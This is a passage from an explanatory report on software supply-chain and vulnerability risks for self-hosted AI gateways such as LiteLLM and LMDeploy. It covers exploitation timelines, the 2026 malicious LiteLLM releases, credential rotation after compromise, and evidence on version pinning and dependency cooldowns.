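
Nobody had published a working exploit, and LMDeploy is a fairly small project with under 8,000 GitHub stars. Sysdig concludes that the advisory, which named the file and the missing check, gave enough detail to build the attack. Even obscure software is evidently not safe for long after a vulnerability in it is described publicly.

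The headline figures of 36 and 12 hours depend on when the clock starts. Both projects published the advisory in their own repository days before GitHub listed it globally, and the time to the first attack looks quite different from there:

| Clock starts at | LiteLLM | LMDeploy |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory in the project's repository | 5 days 7 hours | 3 days 12 hours |
| Global listing on GitHub | 36 hours 7 minutes | 12 hours 31 minutes |
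| Entry in the NVD | Minus 12 days | 30 hours |

Sysdig leaves the repository date out of its count because repository advisories are hard to search across all of GitHub. That is fair for a company that follows thousands of projects, but an operator who runs eight programs can subscribe to the advisories of each. Doing so would have gained the operator almost four days on LiteLLM and almost three on LMDeploy.

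The LMDeploy figure comes from a honeypot, a decoy server that researchers watch, which Sysdig set up only after the advisory had appeared. The honeypot could not have recorded an attack before then, so the first attack may have come earlier than 03:35 on Wednesday. No data show how many real LMDeploy servers were attacked that week.

### Why the published averages seem to conflict

Security companies' published averages for the first attack on a flaw range from 80 days after its publication to seven days before its fix. The companies use different starting points and different sets of flaws. Attackers first exploited the LiteLLM flaw 13 days after its fix, which was a day and a half after its global listing and 12 days before its CVE record. A statistician using the CVE date would count it among flaws exploited before publication, although every operator could have installed the fix before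 the attack.

The figure of 80 days comes from VulnCheck, a company that keeps a catalogue of flaws with evidence of real attacks. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, counted 495 additions in the first half of 2026 and measured the time from the publication of each CVE to the earliest evidence of exploitation. The median had been 120 days in 2025. The additions include flaws of any age, as the breakdown in VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) shows:

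| First evidence of exploitation | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| On or before the day of CVE publication | 116 | 23% |
| 1 to 31 days after | 75 | 15% |
| 32 to 365 days after | 156 | 32% |
| More than a year after | 148 | 30% |

Attackers first used very few of these flaws at around 80 days. They had used 191 of them (39%) within a month, but did not use 55 until more than four years had passed. An operator who treated the median as a deadline would have patched well over a third of the flaws too late.

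Garrity also divides the 495 newly exploited flaws by all CVEs published in the same six months and gets 1.4%, compared with a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. This ratio doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a new flaw, because many of the 495 have CVE numbers from earlier years and attackers will use some of this year's flaws later. The ratio fell mostly because published CVEs grew by 45% over the previous half-year, while newly exploited flaws grew by 10%.

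Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated a mean time to exploitation of minus seven days, measured from the release of the patch (Google Cloud, *M-Trends 2026*, 2026). The average was 63 days in 2018 and minus one in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative value means that attackers were using the flaw before a fix existed, which makes it a zero-day. According to Mandiant (2026), the report's metrics are based on investigations of targeted attacks during 2025. The attackers in such cases are more likely than most to have zero-days.

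A few extreme cases can also shift a mean a lot. Suppose attackers start using nine out of ten flaws ten days after each is fixed, and start using the tenth 160 days before its fix. The mean is minus seven days, which is a poor guide to how quickly to patch a server, because an operator who patched within a week would have been in time for nine of the ten flaws. The negative mean is still a good argument for limiting who can reach the server, since the exposure window for the tenth flaw would have been at least 160 days however fast the operator patched.

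Rapid7, another security company, reports shorter times than VulnCheck. Its *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* gives a median of five days from a flaw's publication to its listing in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities, down from 8.5, and a mean of 28.5 days, down from 61. The gap between median and mean again suggests a few slow cases. CISA's catalogue is much smaller than VulnCheck's, and CISA may list a flaw well after the first attack. Rapid7 (2026) also found that in 2025 attackers used 146 newly disclosed flaws with a severity score of 7 or more, up from 71 the year before. This count excludes old flaws, which are the reason VulnCheck's median is so long.

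Verizon's yearly study of data breaches measures how long defenders take to patch. The median rose from 32 to 43 days. Half of the patching takes longer than that, and within a month attackers use over a third of the flaws in VulnCheck's total, so the gap between Verizon's 43 days and VulnCheck's 80 doesn't show that the typical operator has five weeks to spare. Calculating a typical exposure window would require data on one group of servers from the fix through to the attack, which neither figure provides.

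### How a fix gives the flaw away

Anyone with the old and new versions of an open-source program can list the lines that differ. If the new version adds a check, the surrounding code usually shows what kind of input the old version let through. Attackers have long used patches to find vulnerabilities this way, and they can do so without a security advisory telling them where to look.

LiteLLM included the line "use parameterized query for combined_view token lookup" in the changelog for its release candidate, the trial version that precedes a release, and later in the changelog for the stable version. A reader who knows databases can easily infer from this line that the key lookup had been open to SQL injection. But both changelogs list dozens of other changes, most of them harmless, and hardly any operator would have picked this one out.

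Until recently, most attackers had to read through all the changes in a release to find a security fix. BerriAI sometimes releases several versions of LiteLLM in a week, and an attacker interested in many projects could not have kept up. A language model can go through every release of every project and flag the changes that look like security fixes. According to Sysdig, a model can also write an exploit using a detailed advisory as the prompt.

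There is less direct evidence that attackers work like this. In the LMDeploy case, Sysdig infers it from the speed of the attack and the lack of public exploit code. Clark notes that the LiteLLM attacker knew exact table names and must have either read the project's published database layout or had help from a language model. The published layout would be enough to explain this. If someone had used AI to compare versions of LiteLLM on 13 April, an attack could have followed within hours, but the first one Sysdig saw came after the global listing. The April cases show that attackers act quickly on advisories, but not that they act on releases.

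### LiteLLM's private registry

Six months later, LiteLLM (2026) stated that, because of AI, every public release with a security fix now discloses the flaw, and that the company assumes "attack traffic, that previously followed advisories, now follows releases". If so, the usual practice of releasing a fix a week before explaining it gives operators no head start. The company responded by giving its customers the fix before the public could see it.

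A critical flaw in the LiteLLM gateway affected only deployments with an enterprise licence. An attacker who could reach the gateway could become its administrator without logging in, and in some configurations an administrator can run any program on the machine. On 6 October 2026, LiteLLM's developers finished the fix and set up a private package registry. They tried to notify every enterprise customer and gave each one credentials to download the repaired versions.

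The company kept the fix out of its public releases for three weeks. On 27 October it published the advisory along with fixed versions in four release lines: 1.103.10, 1.104.8, 1.105.6 and 1.106.5.

The pilot was a lot of work for a small company. Ordinary releases continued during the embargo, so the developers had to build, test and publish each one twice, once with the fix for customers and once without it for everyone else. BerriAI's version history lists 29 public versions between 7 and 25 October, not counting release candidates. Many were backports, which apply a repair to older release lines. LiteLLM reports that its release engineers did little else for three weeks and that this would not be sustainable. The company is also replacing the registry, which it built in a hurry, with a permanent one.

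Reaching the customers was harder than building the registry. Every customer had to learn that the fix existed, find out how to get it and install it. This took so long that the embargo lasted three weeks instead of the planned two. Even on the last day, LiteLLM asked customers who had received no notification to get in touch.

LiteLLM calls the pilot a success because customers could get the fix before attackers had the information to exploit the flaw. It doesn't report how many customers had installed the fix by 27 October. Without that number, nobody can tell how much the pilot shortened their exposure windows. For a customer who never saw the notification, the fix and the explanation arrived together on 27 October, as in an ordinary release.

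The pilot did not test the hardest case, because users without a licence did not have the flaw. A flaw in the open-source code would affect them too, and they would have to wait for the fix while customers upgraded. An embargo postpones the earliest date on which these users can install the fix. If it postpones the first attack by the same amount, their exposure window stays the same length. But if an attacker finds the flaw independently, or obtains the repaired package from a customer, the first attack can come during the embargo, when they have no fix to install. The risk of a leak grows with each customer who receives credentials. LiteLLM is written mainly in Python, which is normally distributed as readable source code, so a leaked package would probably reveal what was repaired.

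LiteLLM promises that all fixes will eventually become public and says it is considering how to support open-source users through the new registry. Opening the registry to everyone would defeat its purpose, since attackers could also sign up. Vetting might work for universities and known companies, but hardly for an individual with a server at home. A short embargo with a fixed end date seems defensible for a flaw in the shared code, but extending it because some customers are slow to respond is harder to justify to people who are not allowed to upgrade at all.

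### Whether AI makes every update urgent

Garrity's figures give operators some reason to doubt that they must install every security update at once, even if attackers can turn any fix into an exploit within hours. Of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with the help of AI, attackers were known to have used 14, or 1.3%, about the same as the overall ratio of 1.4%. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a large effort to find flaws with AI, had reported 23,019 findings. Only 126 of them had led to published CVEs, and attackers had used one. Garrity concludes that the danger has been real but modest, and overhyped relative to the evidence.

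The comparison is weaker than it looks. With only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.7% to 2.2%. The number of cases will probably rise, because many of the AI-discovered flaws were recent when Garrity counted them, and 61% of the flaws in VulnCheck's table first showed evidence of exploitation more than a month after publication. The overall ratio, by contrast, includes old flaws that attackers had years to exploit.

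More importantly, the figures show only whether attackers favour flaws that AI has found. LiteLLM's developers are concerned that attackers use AI to exploit any flaw once a fix is public, however the flaw was found, and no catalogue records how an attacker wrote an exploit. The data also end in June 2026, before the months in which the developers say the threat changed.

Other VulnCheck figures better show whether AI has generally accelerated attacks. If it had, more flaws should have been attacked soon after publication. Garrity finds that about 200 were attacked within 31 days, much as in 2024 and 2025, even though far more CVEs were published. The share exploited on or before publication fell from 29% to 23%. Only the drop in the median from 120 to 80 days suggests faster attacks, and a median can fall simply because fewer very old flaws are counted. Up to the middle of 2026, then, attackers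 were not keeping pace with new flaws, and most updates could wait for a normal maintenance day.

A few could not, including some in self-hosted AI systems. VulnCheck's list for the half-year includes 28 exploited flaws in AI products, among them LiteLLM, Ollama and Dify. Attackers could exploit the LiteLLM and LMDeploy flaws without logging in, and both programs were often reachable from outside and gave access to valuable credentials. Updating the example company's gateway would have been much less urgent, because only the chat application and the company's staff could connect to it.

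CISA's current directive on patching also sorts flaws by risk. As Garrity summarises it, the shortest deadline is three days, for flaws with features such as known exploitation, public exposure or easily automated attacks. Three days from the global listing would have been too long for an exposed LiteLLM or LMDeploy server, because both attacks came within 37 hours, with no known exploitation before then to serve as a warning.

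## Malicious releases that arrive as ordinary updates

When an attacker puts harmful code into a genuine package or image, the malicious release has the right name and comes from the usual registry, so an operator's normal update routine will install it.

A vulnerable release does no harm until an attacker finds the server and uses the flaw. LiteLLM 1.83.6 had the database flaw that attackers exploited in April, but a company ran little risk if only its own staff could reach its gateway. The malicious LiteLLM 1.82.8, however, began copying passwords the next time Python started on the machine. It also connected to the attackers from the server itself, so limits on who could connect to the server would not have stopped it.

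Most malware on PyPI is easier to avoid than a malicious update to a genuine package. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that attackers usually upload malware as a new package, often with a name similar to a popular one, and hope that people install it by mistake. Users can prevent that mistake by copying the name from the project's own documentation, but this doesn't help when the genuine package contains the malware.

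Attackers can also exploit private package names. An organisation may keep an internal package on its own registry under a name that nobody has registered on PyPI. If an attacker registers that name on PyPI, an installer that searches both registries may pick the attacker's package. This happened to PyTorch in December 2022, when people who installed its nightly test builds on Linux received a stranger's `torchtriton` from PyPI instead of the project's own package of that name.

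In December 2024, attackers exploited the build process of Ultralytics, a popular image-recognition library, to publish official releases that mined cryptocurrency on users' machines.

### March 2026: a stolen publishing token

The first attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, an open-source security scanner used in LiteLLM's build process. According to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026), a group called TeamPCP took over Trivy's release tags on 19 March and pointed them to a malicious version. LiteLLM's build process did not specify an exact version of Trivy, so it fetched the malicious one.

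*Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. All the build steps shared one environment, which held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI and the container registries. The scanner could read these credentials even though it didn't need them. The attackers used the PyPI token to upload their own packages directly, without changing LiteLLM's public source code. Version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC on 24 March, and 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later.

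Both versions searched the machine for cloud credentials, SSH keys (which give access to other machines), database passwords and other secrets. They encrypted what they found and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. They also installed a background program called "System Telemetry Service", which checked the attackers' server every five minutes for new code to run. On Kubernetes, which runs containers across a group of machines, the malware tried to spread to every machine in the group.

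Callum McMahon of FutureSearch discovered the attack because the attackers had made a mistake. McMahon was testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor when the computer ran out of memory. The plugin depended on LiteLLM, and the installer had fetched version 1.82.8. The malware started a new Python process, which triggered the malware again and started another, and so on. McMahon investigated with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and later published the conversation (Willison, 2026). It includes a warning that the package was still online and that someone had to tell PyPI immediately.

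At 11:48, McMahon described the malware in a public issue on LiteLLM's GitHub page. An hour later the attackers flooded the issue with 88 comments from 73 hijacked accounts in under two minutes, then used a LiteLLM maintainer's account to close it as "not planned". An operator who checked the page then might have taken the report for a false alarm. Others continued the discussion elsewhere, and PyPI received 13 reports from users.

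Operators who relied on a scanner would have heard about the backdoor too late. The official Python advisory, reproduced in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* (Schaumann, 2026), appeared at 16:15. PyPI had deleted both versions 48 minutes earlier and blocked their installation well before that.

### How long the March releases were online

Published accounts disagree about when PyPI blocked the two versions. Dholakia and Jaffer say they were online for about 40 minutes, and SOCRadar (2026), a security company, says PyPI removed them within the hour. PyPI and Snyk give much longer times. Counting from the first upload at 10:39, the four accounts imply these end times:

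| Account | Time online | Implied end (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| Dholakia and Jaffer | About 40 minutes | 11:19 |
| SOCRadar | Under an hour | Before 11:39 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | 13:11 |
| Snyk | About 3 hours | About 13:38 |

The two short figures cannot be right, because McMahon opened the GitHub issue at 11:48 and PyPI received its first report 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. PyPI is the best source for the total because its staff blocked the package. PyPI's report gives no clock times, so the total may start from the upload of 1.82.8, which would move the end to 13:24, closer to Snyk's estimate.

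An operator who relied on the 40-minute figure when checking installation logs would have cleared a machine that installed LiteLLM at noon. Dholakia and Jaffer's instructions, which tell users to check everything installed between 10:39 and 16:00, are safer than their summary.

### Who received the March releases

PyPI counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two versions, or about 780 a minute. All versions of LiteLLM together average roughly 1,700 a minute, and PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations were taking whatever version was newest. Based on Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads on a normal day, the share would be closer to a third. These figures don't show how many machines were infected, because the count includes downloads by automated builds, mirrors (copies of the registry) and security researchers.

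Dholakia and Jaffer list several groups who were safe, including users of LiteLLM's hosted service, people who installed from the source code on GitHub, and anyone who stayed on version 1.82.6 or earlier. The official container image was also clean, because its build used a list of exact versions. The example company runs that image, so its gateway would have been unaffected.

A developer's laptop at the same company might still have been infected. LiteLLM is a transitive dependency of many AI tools, as it was of McMahon's plugin, so someone who installed such a tool during those hours could have received a malicious version without ever having heard of LiteLLM. Snyk lists ten projects that took steps that day to exclude the two versions, including CrewAI, a framework for building AI agents, and MLflow, which tracks machine-learning experiments. The company would have had to check the full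 list of installed packages on its laptops and build machines, as well as on its server, to find out whether it had installed the malware.

### October 2026: a malicious release from LiteLLM's own pipeline

In response to the March attack, LiteLLM's developers introduced a separate repository for releases, short-lived credentials in place of the stored PyPI token, and signed container images (Park, 2026, *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격*). In October, another attacker got around these measures by taking control of the repositories and using LiteLLM's own release pipeline. The resulting release had a valid signature, which proved only that the pipeline had built it.

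*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a mistake five months earlier. On 27 May, someone at LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file that contained the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The company noticed quickly, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but it never revoked the master key.

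On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform and found a GitHub access token there. The agents needed a token to propose code changes, but this one belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation and gave full control of every repository. GitHub treats this kind of token as having already passed two-factor authentication, so the attacker could change sensitive settings without the owner's second factor.

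The attacker then ran build jobs that collected more secrets, including two engineers' tokens, and tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a different repository. LiteLLM's approval rules blocked the change, so the attacker switched them off with the owner's token. The attacker used one engineer's token to start the release and the other's to approve it.

Normally, the approval has to come from a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the developers had relaxed this rule to let any two engineers publish a release, because they needed to issue fixes more often. The embargo on the enterprise flaw was in its third week, and the extra work it caused was probably the reason for the change. Jensen and Wang doubt that relaxing the rule was decisive, since the attacker could have removed the rule with the owner's token.

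The malicious version, 1.107.0, reached users through three channels on 21 October. Park gives these times in UTC:

| Channel | What contained the malware | Online | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyPI | Version 1.107.0 for every operating system | 11:39 to 13:23 | 1 hour 43 minutes |
| GitHub's container registry | `v1.107.0`, `latest`, `main-latest`, `main-stable` | 11:46 to 13:51 | 2 hours 4 minutes |
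| Docker Hub | The same four tags | 11:46 to 14:20 | 2 hours 33 minutes |

This time the official container images were infected, so the example company's gateway was at risk. If the company used `latest` and an automatic updater checked for new images at noon, the malware would have been running a few minutes later. Choosing `main-stable` would have made no difference. Operators who had pinned an earlier version and enterprise customers who used the private registry were unaffected.

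Park, following LiteLLM, counts a container deployment as affected if it ran one of these images during the hours in the table. Operators need a broader criterion, because removing an image from a registry doesn't remove copies already downloaded. An image pulled at 14:00 and started the next morning contained the same malware.

Careful testing might not have caught the malware in LiteLLM 1.107.0. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports that both release candidates were clean, so an operator could have tested the second one for days, found nothing wrong and then installed an infected final release. Reading the source code on GitHub would not have helped either, because the harmful files were not in any public commit.

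The security company Upwind first reported the malware, according to Park. Jensen and Wang say LiteLLM learned of it shortly before 13:00, which was 6 a.m. in California. PyPI stopped distributing the package within about half an hour. The images on Docker Hub stayed up for another hour while LiteLLM woke the people who had access to that account.

Martin (2026) reports in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google, put the number of downloads at about 49,000. This is fewer than in March, partly because the package was online for less time. The figure comes from PyPI download statistics, so it excludes the container images, which were available for longer and are how a server like the example company's would normally receive LiteLLM.

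*LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (Markovic, 2026) reports that LiteLLM first believed the attacker had entered an internal gateway, possibly through a recently patched vulnerability, and taken tokens from its logs. A day later, Jensen and Wang's account replaced this theory, tracing the attack to a key that LiteLLM had failed to revoke. An operator who had read only the early news reports might have wrongly concluded that installing LiteLLM's latest security fixes would prevent a similar attack.

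### Code that runs without an import

A Python program normally runs a package's code only after importing it, which means loading it by name. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that the malware in version 1.82.7 was in the file for LiteLLM's gateway, so it did nothing until a program imported that file. Installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger its malware.

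The difference was a startup file. Each time Python starts, it checks the folder of installed packages for files that adjust its settings. These files have legitimate uses, such as telling Python where to find more packages or starting a monitoring tool before the main program. Python runs some of their contents as code, and any package can add such a file during installation. The code then runs whenever Python starts with that folder, even for programs that don't use the package. The installer, pip, is a Python program, so using it to remove the malware can run the malware again.

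Version 1.107.0 used two startup files. One ran a program that stole credentials. On Linux and macOS, the other started a background process that repeated the theft every hour and also downloaded and ran whatever code the attacker supplied.

An operator therefore cannot dismiss a malicious package just because nobody used it. The damage does depend on where the package was installed, because separate containers have separate package folders. A startup file in the example company's LiteLLM container would not run when Open WebUI starts Python in its own container. But the attacker would have little need to go further, because the company keeps the keys to its paid services in the LiteLLM container.

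### Why a gateway is a valuable target

A gateway holds the keys to every model service an organisation pays for, and often has access to cloud accounts as well, whereas most programs hold only the passwords they need for their own work. The attackers in the March campaign worked their way through developers' tools, and LiteLLM happened to use one of them. The security company Trend Micro found that the campaign had not specifically targeted AI systems.

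The October attacker clearly knew what a gateway contains. If the malware found the address of a LiteLLM database, it copied the tables that store keys for outside model services. The April attack had much the same target.

Attackers can easily make money from such keys. Martin reports that about four and a half hours after the upload of 1.107.0, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models they gave access to. In a practice called LLMjacking, criminals run AI services on other people's accounts and leave the owners with the bill. When Martin wrote, five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the October release, though victims often have reasons not to disclose one.

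Attackers who steal a token for publishing another package from a developer's machine can also put malware into that package and infect its users. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) reports that TeamPCP published two malicious versions of Telnyx, a package for a phone and messaging service, three days after the March attack on LiteLLM.

### The mistralai release that missed LiteLLM

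On 11 May 2026, researchers at the security company Aikido discovered another campaign, which LiteLLM says covered more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages. One of the Python packages was `mistralai`, which the French AI company Mistral provides so that programs can use its models. Dholakia and Jaffer say TeamPCP uploaded a version, 2.4.6, that Mistral never released.

LiteLLM's developers had written their own code for sending requests to Mistral's models and did not use the `mistralai` package. An operator who used Mistral's models through LiteLLM therefore had nothing to fix unless someone had installed `mistralai` separately in the same environment.

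An operator therefore can't reliably tell from a program's features which malicious releases can reach it, and has to check the list of installed packages. The case also shows one benefit of having fewer dependencies. LiteLLM's developers have to maintain the code themselves, however, and they still rely on a general-purpose package, httpx, to send the requests. This seems worthwhile for a simple connection to a web service, but hardly anyone could replace PyTorch in the same way.

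### What ends the incident

Installing a fixed version may be enough after a vulnerable release if nobody exploited the flaw, but it may not be enough after a malicious release. The attacker may already have copied the server's credentials, which work from any computer until someone revokes them. The malware may also have installed other programs, which stay on the machine when the operator replaces the package.

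Advice on cleaning an infected machine varies. For the October release, Park reports that LiteLLM told users to delete the malicious files, then install 1.106.2 and replace every secret the machine could access. For the March release, Snyk advised installing a clean version in a fresh environment instead of upgrading the old one. Snyk's approach is safer for both incidents. The malware could download and run any code the attacker chose, so a list of known malicious files may not cover everything on a particular machine.

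For the example company, this means rebuilding the server from a clean copy of the operating system and known clean images. It can restore its conversations and documents from a backup, but it should reinstall the programs. Replacing only the LiteLLM container might be enough if the container had no access to the rest of the server, but that is hard to prove afterwards. Spending a day rebuilding one server does less harm than overlooking a hidden program.

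The company should first disconnect the server and copy its disk for investigators. It should then revoke the old credentials from a different computer, without waiting for the rebuild, because attackers may try them within hours. New credentials should go only onto the rebuilt server, because the October malware runs hourly and could steal any that an administrator typed into the infected one.

The company also cannot work out which credentials the attacker took and replace only those. The malware encrypted the data before sending it, so even a full recording of the network traffic would not show what was in it. The company has to assume the loss of everything the malware could reach:

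| Credential | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Keys for the two paid model services | Create new keys with each provider, revoke the old ones and check recent bills |
| Password of the gateway's database | Change it and look for unfamiliar accounts |
| SSH keys on the server | Create new keys and remove the old ones from every machine that accepts them |
| Logins for code repositories and registries | Revoke them and check for changes or releases that nobody at the company made |
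| Access to cloud services | End active sessions and replace the access keys |
| Passwords in a cloud secret store | Replace every password that the server had permission to read |

People tend to forget the passwords in the last row because they were never on the server's disk. The March malware requested them from Amazon's secret store using the server's access rights.

Creating a new key is not enough if the old one still works. LiteLLM's developers removed their exposed master key from public view in May and knew they had to revoke it, but the attacker could still use it in October. After the attack, the developers set out to revoke every token for every internal system and outside service, including tokens they had no evidence the attacker had taken.

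Stolen credentials can also circulate for months. In August, the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Markovic. A link does not prove that attackers entered a company's systems, since the archive may only mention its domain. But if one of these companies had moved to a clean version of LiteLLM in March without changing its passwords, any in the archive that worked then would still have worked in August.

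## Fixing versions and waiting before installing

LiteLLM's malicious releases of March and October 2026 stayed on PyPI for about three hours at most, and they did not reach machines that installed nothing new in those hours. Operators can deliberately delay installing new releases by pinning exact versions until they choose to update, or by refusing any release that is only a few days old, but both practices also delay fixes.

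### From floating ranges to upload queues

Suppose the example company has a small Python script that checks every night whether its gateway still answers. The script uses httpx to send its requests. Its requirements file, the list of packages that pip should install, has one line:

```
httpx>=0.27,<1.0
```

This is a floating range. A new installation normally gets the newest httpx version between the two limits automatically, whether that version contains a fix or malicious code.

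Pinning replaces the range with a single version:

```
httpx==0.28.1
```

The pin covers only httpx. This version also needs anyio, certifi, idna and httpcore, and accepts any version of the first three and any 1.x version of httpcore. If an attacker published a malicious version of certifi tonight, a new installation tomorrow could still include it.

A lock file fixes the whole tree. It lists every package the installer chose, direct or transitive, usually with a hash of each file:

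```
httpx==0.28.1      --hash=sha256:...
httpcore==1.0.9    --hash=sha256:...
certifi==2025.4.26 --hash=sha256:...
# the other packages follow in the same way
```

pip rejects a download whose hash differs from the recorded one. Nobody writes these lists by hand. When Willison (2026) asked pip 26.1 to lock two programs and all their dependencies, the resulting file had 519 lines. pip's support for this lock format is still experimental, according to InfoQ (2026).

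With a cooldown, the company can keep the original range and add a condition to the command:

```
pip install --uploaded-prior-to=P7D -r requirements.txt
```

pip then ignores everything uploaded in the last seven days, for httpx and for its dependencies, and installs the newest versions that remain. A cooldown works best together with a lock file. The lock file keeps the script unchanged between updates, and the cooldown prevents a developer who refreshes the lock file at the wrong hour from recording a malicious version in it.

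PyPI does not currently have an upload queue. If it did, it would accept a new httpx release from the developers but wait a few days before offering it to anyone. The waiting would then happen at the registry, and the company would go back to its first requirements file and a plain `pip install`.

### Why pinning direct dependencies achieves so little

Security guides often recommend pinning. He, Vasilescu and Kästner (2025), in *Pinning Is Futile*, tested the advice on npm, the JavaScript registry and its installer. They took 10,000 npm packages and 10,000 other projects from GitHub, copied each project's dependency list, and pinned every direct dependency in the copy to the lowest version its range allowed. Using an undocumented npm option, they then worked out what npm would have installed from the original and pinned lists on five dates between September 2022 and September 2023.

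Nobody edited either list during the simulated year, so the results describe projects whose developers do nothing. These are the averages per project over the five dates:

| Measure | Original list | Direct dependencies pinned |
|---|---|---|
| Version requirements that still float | 432.4 | 427.8 |
| Automatic updates since the start | 30.3 | 24.9 |
| Dependencies with a known vulnerability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
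| Outdated direct dependencies | 5.96 | 8.78 |
| Packages installed in several versions | 22.4 | 23.5 |

Pinning removed about 1% of the floating requirements, through which a malicious update could enter without anyone deciding to install it. It also increased the number of vulnerable dependencies by 27%. The benefit is small because developers can pin only the packages they name themselves. The median GitHub project in the sample named 11 packages, which brought in another 150.

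He and colleagues then estimated how the effect depends on the size of the dependency graph, meaning the project's whole set of direct and transitive dependencies. If F is the number of floating requirements and N the number of packages, their model gives

change in ln(F + 1) from pinning = −0.519 + 0.084 × ln(N)

This works out at about 17% fewer floating requirements for a graph of 50 packages and about 6% more for a graph of 1,000. The effect changes sign at 498 packages (the rounded coefficients above give about 480). In the 26% of the GitHub projects that were at least that large, pinning slightly increased the exposure it was meant to reduce.

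Pinning one package can add another whose version can change by itself, because npm can install several versions of the same package. Suppose a program needs a chart library and a colour library, and the chart library also needs the colour library in version 1.4 or any later 1.x. If the program accepts everything from 1.2 up to 2.0, npm can install version 1.5 once for both. If the program pins 1.2, no single version suits both, so npm installs 1.2 for the program and 1.5 for the chart library. The older version may need a helper package that 1.5 no longer uses. Unless the colour library's developers pinned that helper, the project now has one more package that can change by itself.

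The measure used by He and colleagues probably overstates the harm somewhat, because it counts every floating requirement, including an extra one for a package that already floated elsewhere in the graph. The extra requirement helps an attacker only if it allows a version that the others exclude.

Python installers can't create such duplicates, because they place only one version of each package in an environment. The documentation for uv, Astral's faster alternative to pip, gives the example of a project in which one part requires numpy 2.1.2 and another requires 2.0.0, which makes uv stop with an error. The threshold of 498 packages therefore shouldn't be applied to a Python server. He et al. expect pinning to have a marginal benefit in ecosystems that allow only one version of each package, and to cause many more conflicts. vLLM users met such a conflict when vLLM required exactly PyTorch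 2.9.0.

The paper's title overstates its findings, since He and colleagues recommend that application developers lock the entire dependency graph. In their sample, 44% of GitHub projects kept a shared lock file. A similar list of fixed versions protected LiteLLM's official container image in March. But a lock file protects only the application that has it. When somebody installs a library, npm ignores the library's own lock file.

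He and colleagues also simulated how well a few well-placed maintainers could protect everyone else. They built a network of 1.57 million npm packages and assumed that attackers would pick targets at random from the 1,000 packages with the widest reach. Without any defence, an average attack affected 1.93% of npm downloads. They then chose packages through which many dependency paths run, weighted by downloads, and assumed that the maintainers of these packages pinned their dependencies and reviewed every update. Under transitive pinning, which npm doesn't offer, a package would also pass its complete lock file on to its users.

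| Defended packages | Reduction with ordinary pinning | Reduction with transitive pinning |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12% | 51% |
| 100 | 30% | 76% |

With 100 defended packages, an average attack would affect 1.35% of downloads under ordinary pinning, but only 0.47% under transitive pinning. These are best cases, because the simulated maintainers review updates instantly and never overlook malware. The simulation also assumes that a malicious release stays available long enough for careful maintainers to limit the attack. He and colleagues cite an average availability of 209 days from an older collection of attacks, and acknowledge that the debate would matter less if registries removed malware quickly.

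### The case for waiting

The argument for cooldowns, or waiting before installing new releases, depends on registries removing malicious releases quickly, as they often have in recent attacks on popular packages. William Woodruff named the practice in November 2025 (Willison, 2025). Attackers may prepare for months, but users are harmed only once the malicious release is out. Woodruff examined ten prominent attacks and found that users were exposed for less than a week in eight of them. Waiting 14 days would have avoided all but one, according to a passage that the blogger insanitybit quotes.

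For a cooldown to help, somebody must find the malware without help from the people who are waiting, and the wait must do little harm. *Dependency-cooldown discussions warm up* (Brockmeier, 2026) reports that Woodruff believes both conditions hold. He considers cooldowns free and easy, and estimates that they reduce exposure by 80% to 90%.

With only ten attacks, even if they were a random sample, eight out of ten would be compatible with a true share between about 44% and 97%. The sample was also not random, because a list of known attacks leaves out those nobody has noticed. Other evidence also suggests that windows are short, at least for popular packages. GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* draws on 21 widely reported incidents between 2018 and 2026 and concludes that waiting could have filtered out most of the short-lived releases. In one of the largest incidents, in September 2025, malicious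 versions of chalk, debug and other JavaScript packages were online for about two hours.

Datadog's *The case for dependency cooldowns in a post-axios world* (2026) describes two more attacks, which lasted three to four hours, and calculates that a 12-hour cooldown would have stopped both. Half of the organisations Datadog studied had used at least one dependency within a day of its release. The 209-day average is probably so much longer because few people examine obscure packages. A cooldown may therefore protect an operator less from malicious code in a little-known transitive dependency than in LiteLLM itself.

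Patient attackers are a problem for any fixed wait. Datadog warns that they may write malware that stays inactive until the usual cooldown has passed. insanitybit points out more broadly that Woodruff's figures date from a time when targets updated quickly, and that attackers would adapt if most targets waited. The backdoor in xz, a Linux compression tool, went unnoticed for five weeks, until somebody investigated why a system was running slowly.

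Attackers who keep malware dormant to outlast a cooldown risk having it detected first. Scanners and researchers can examine the package in the meantime, and its publisher may discover the unauthorised release before it has harmed anyone. Malware hidden well enough to survive that inspection would probably survive a cooldown of any practical length.

### Free riders and upload queues

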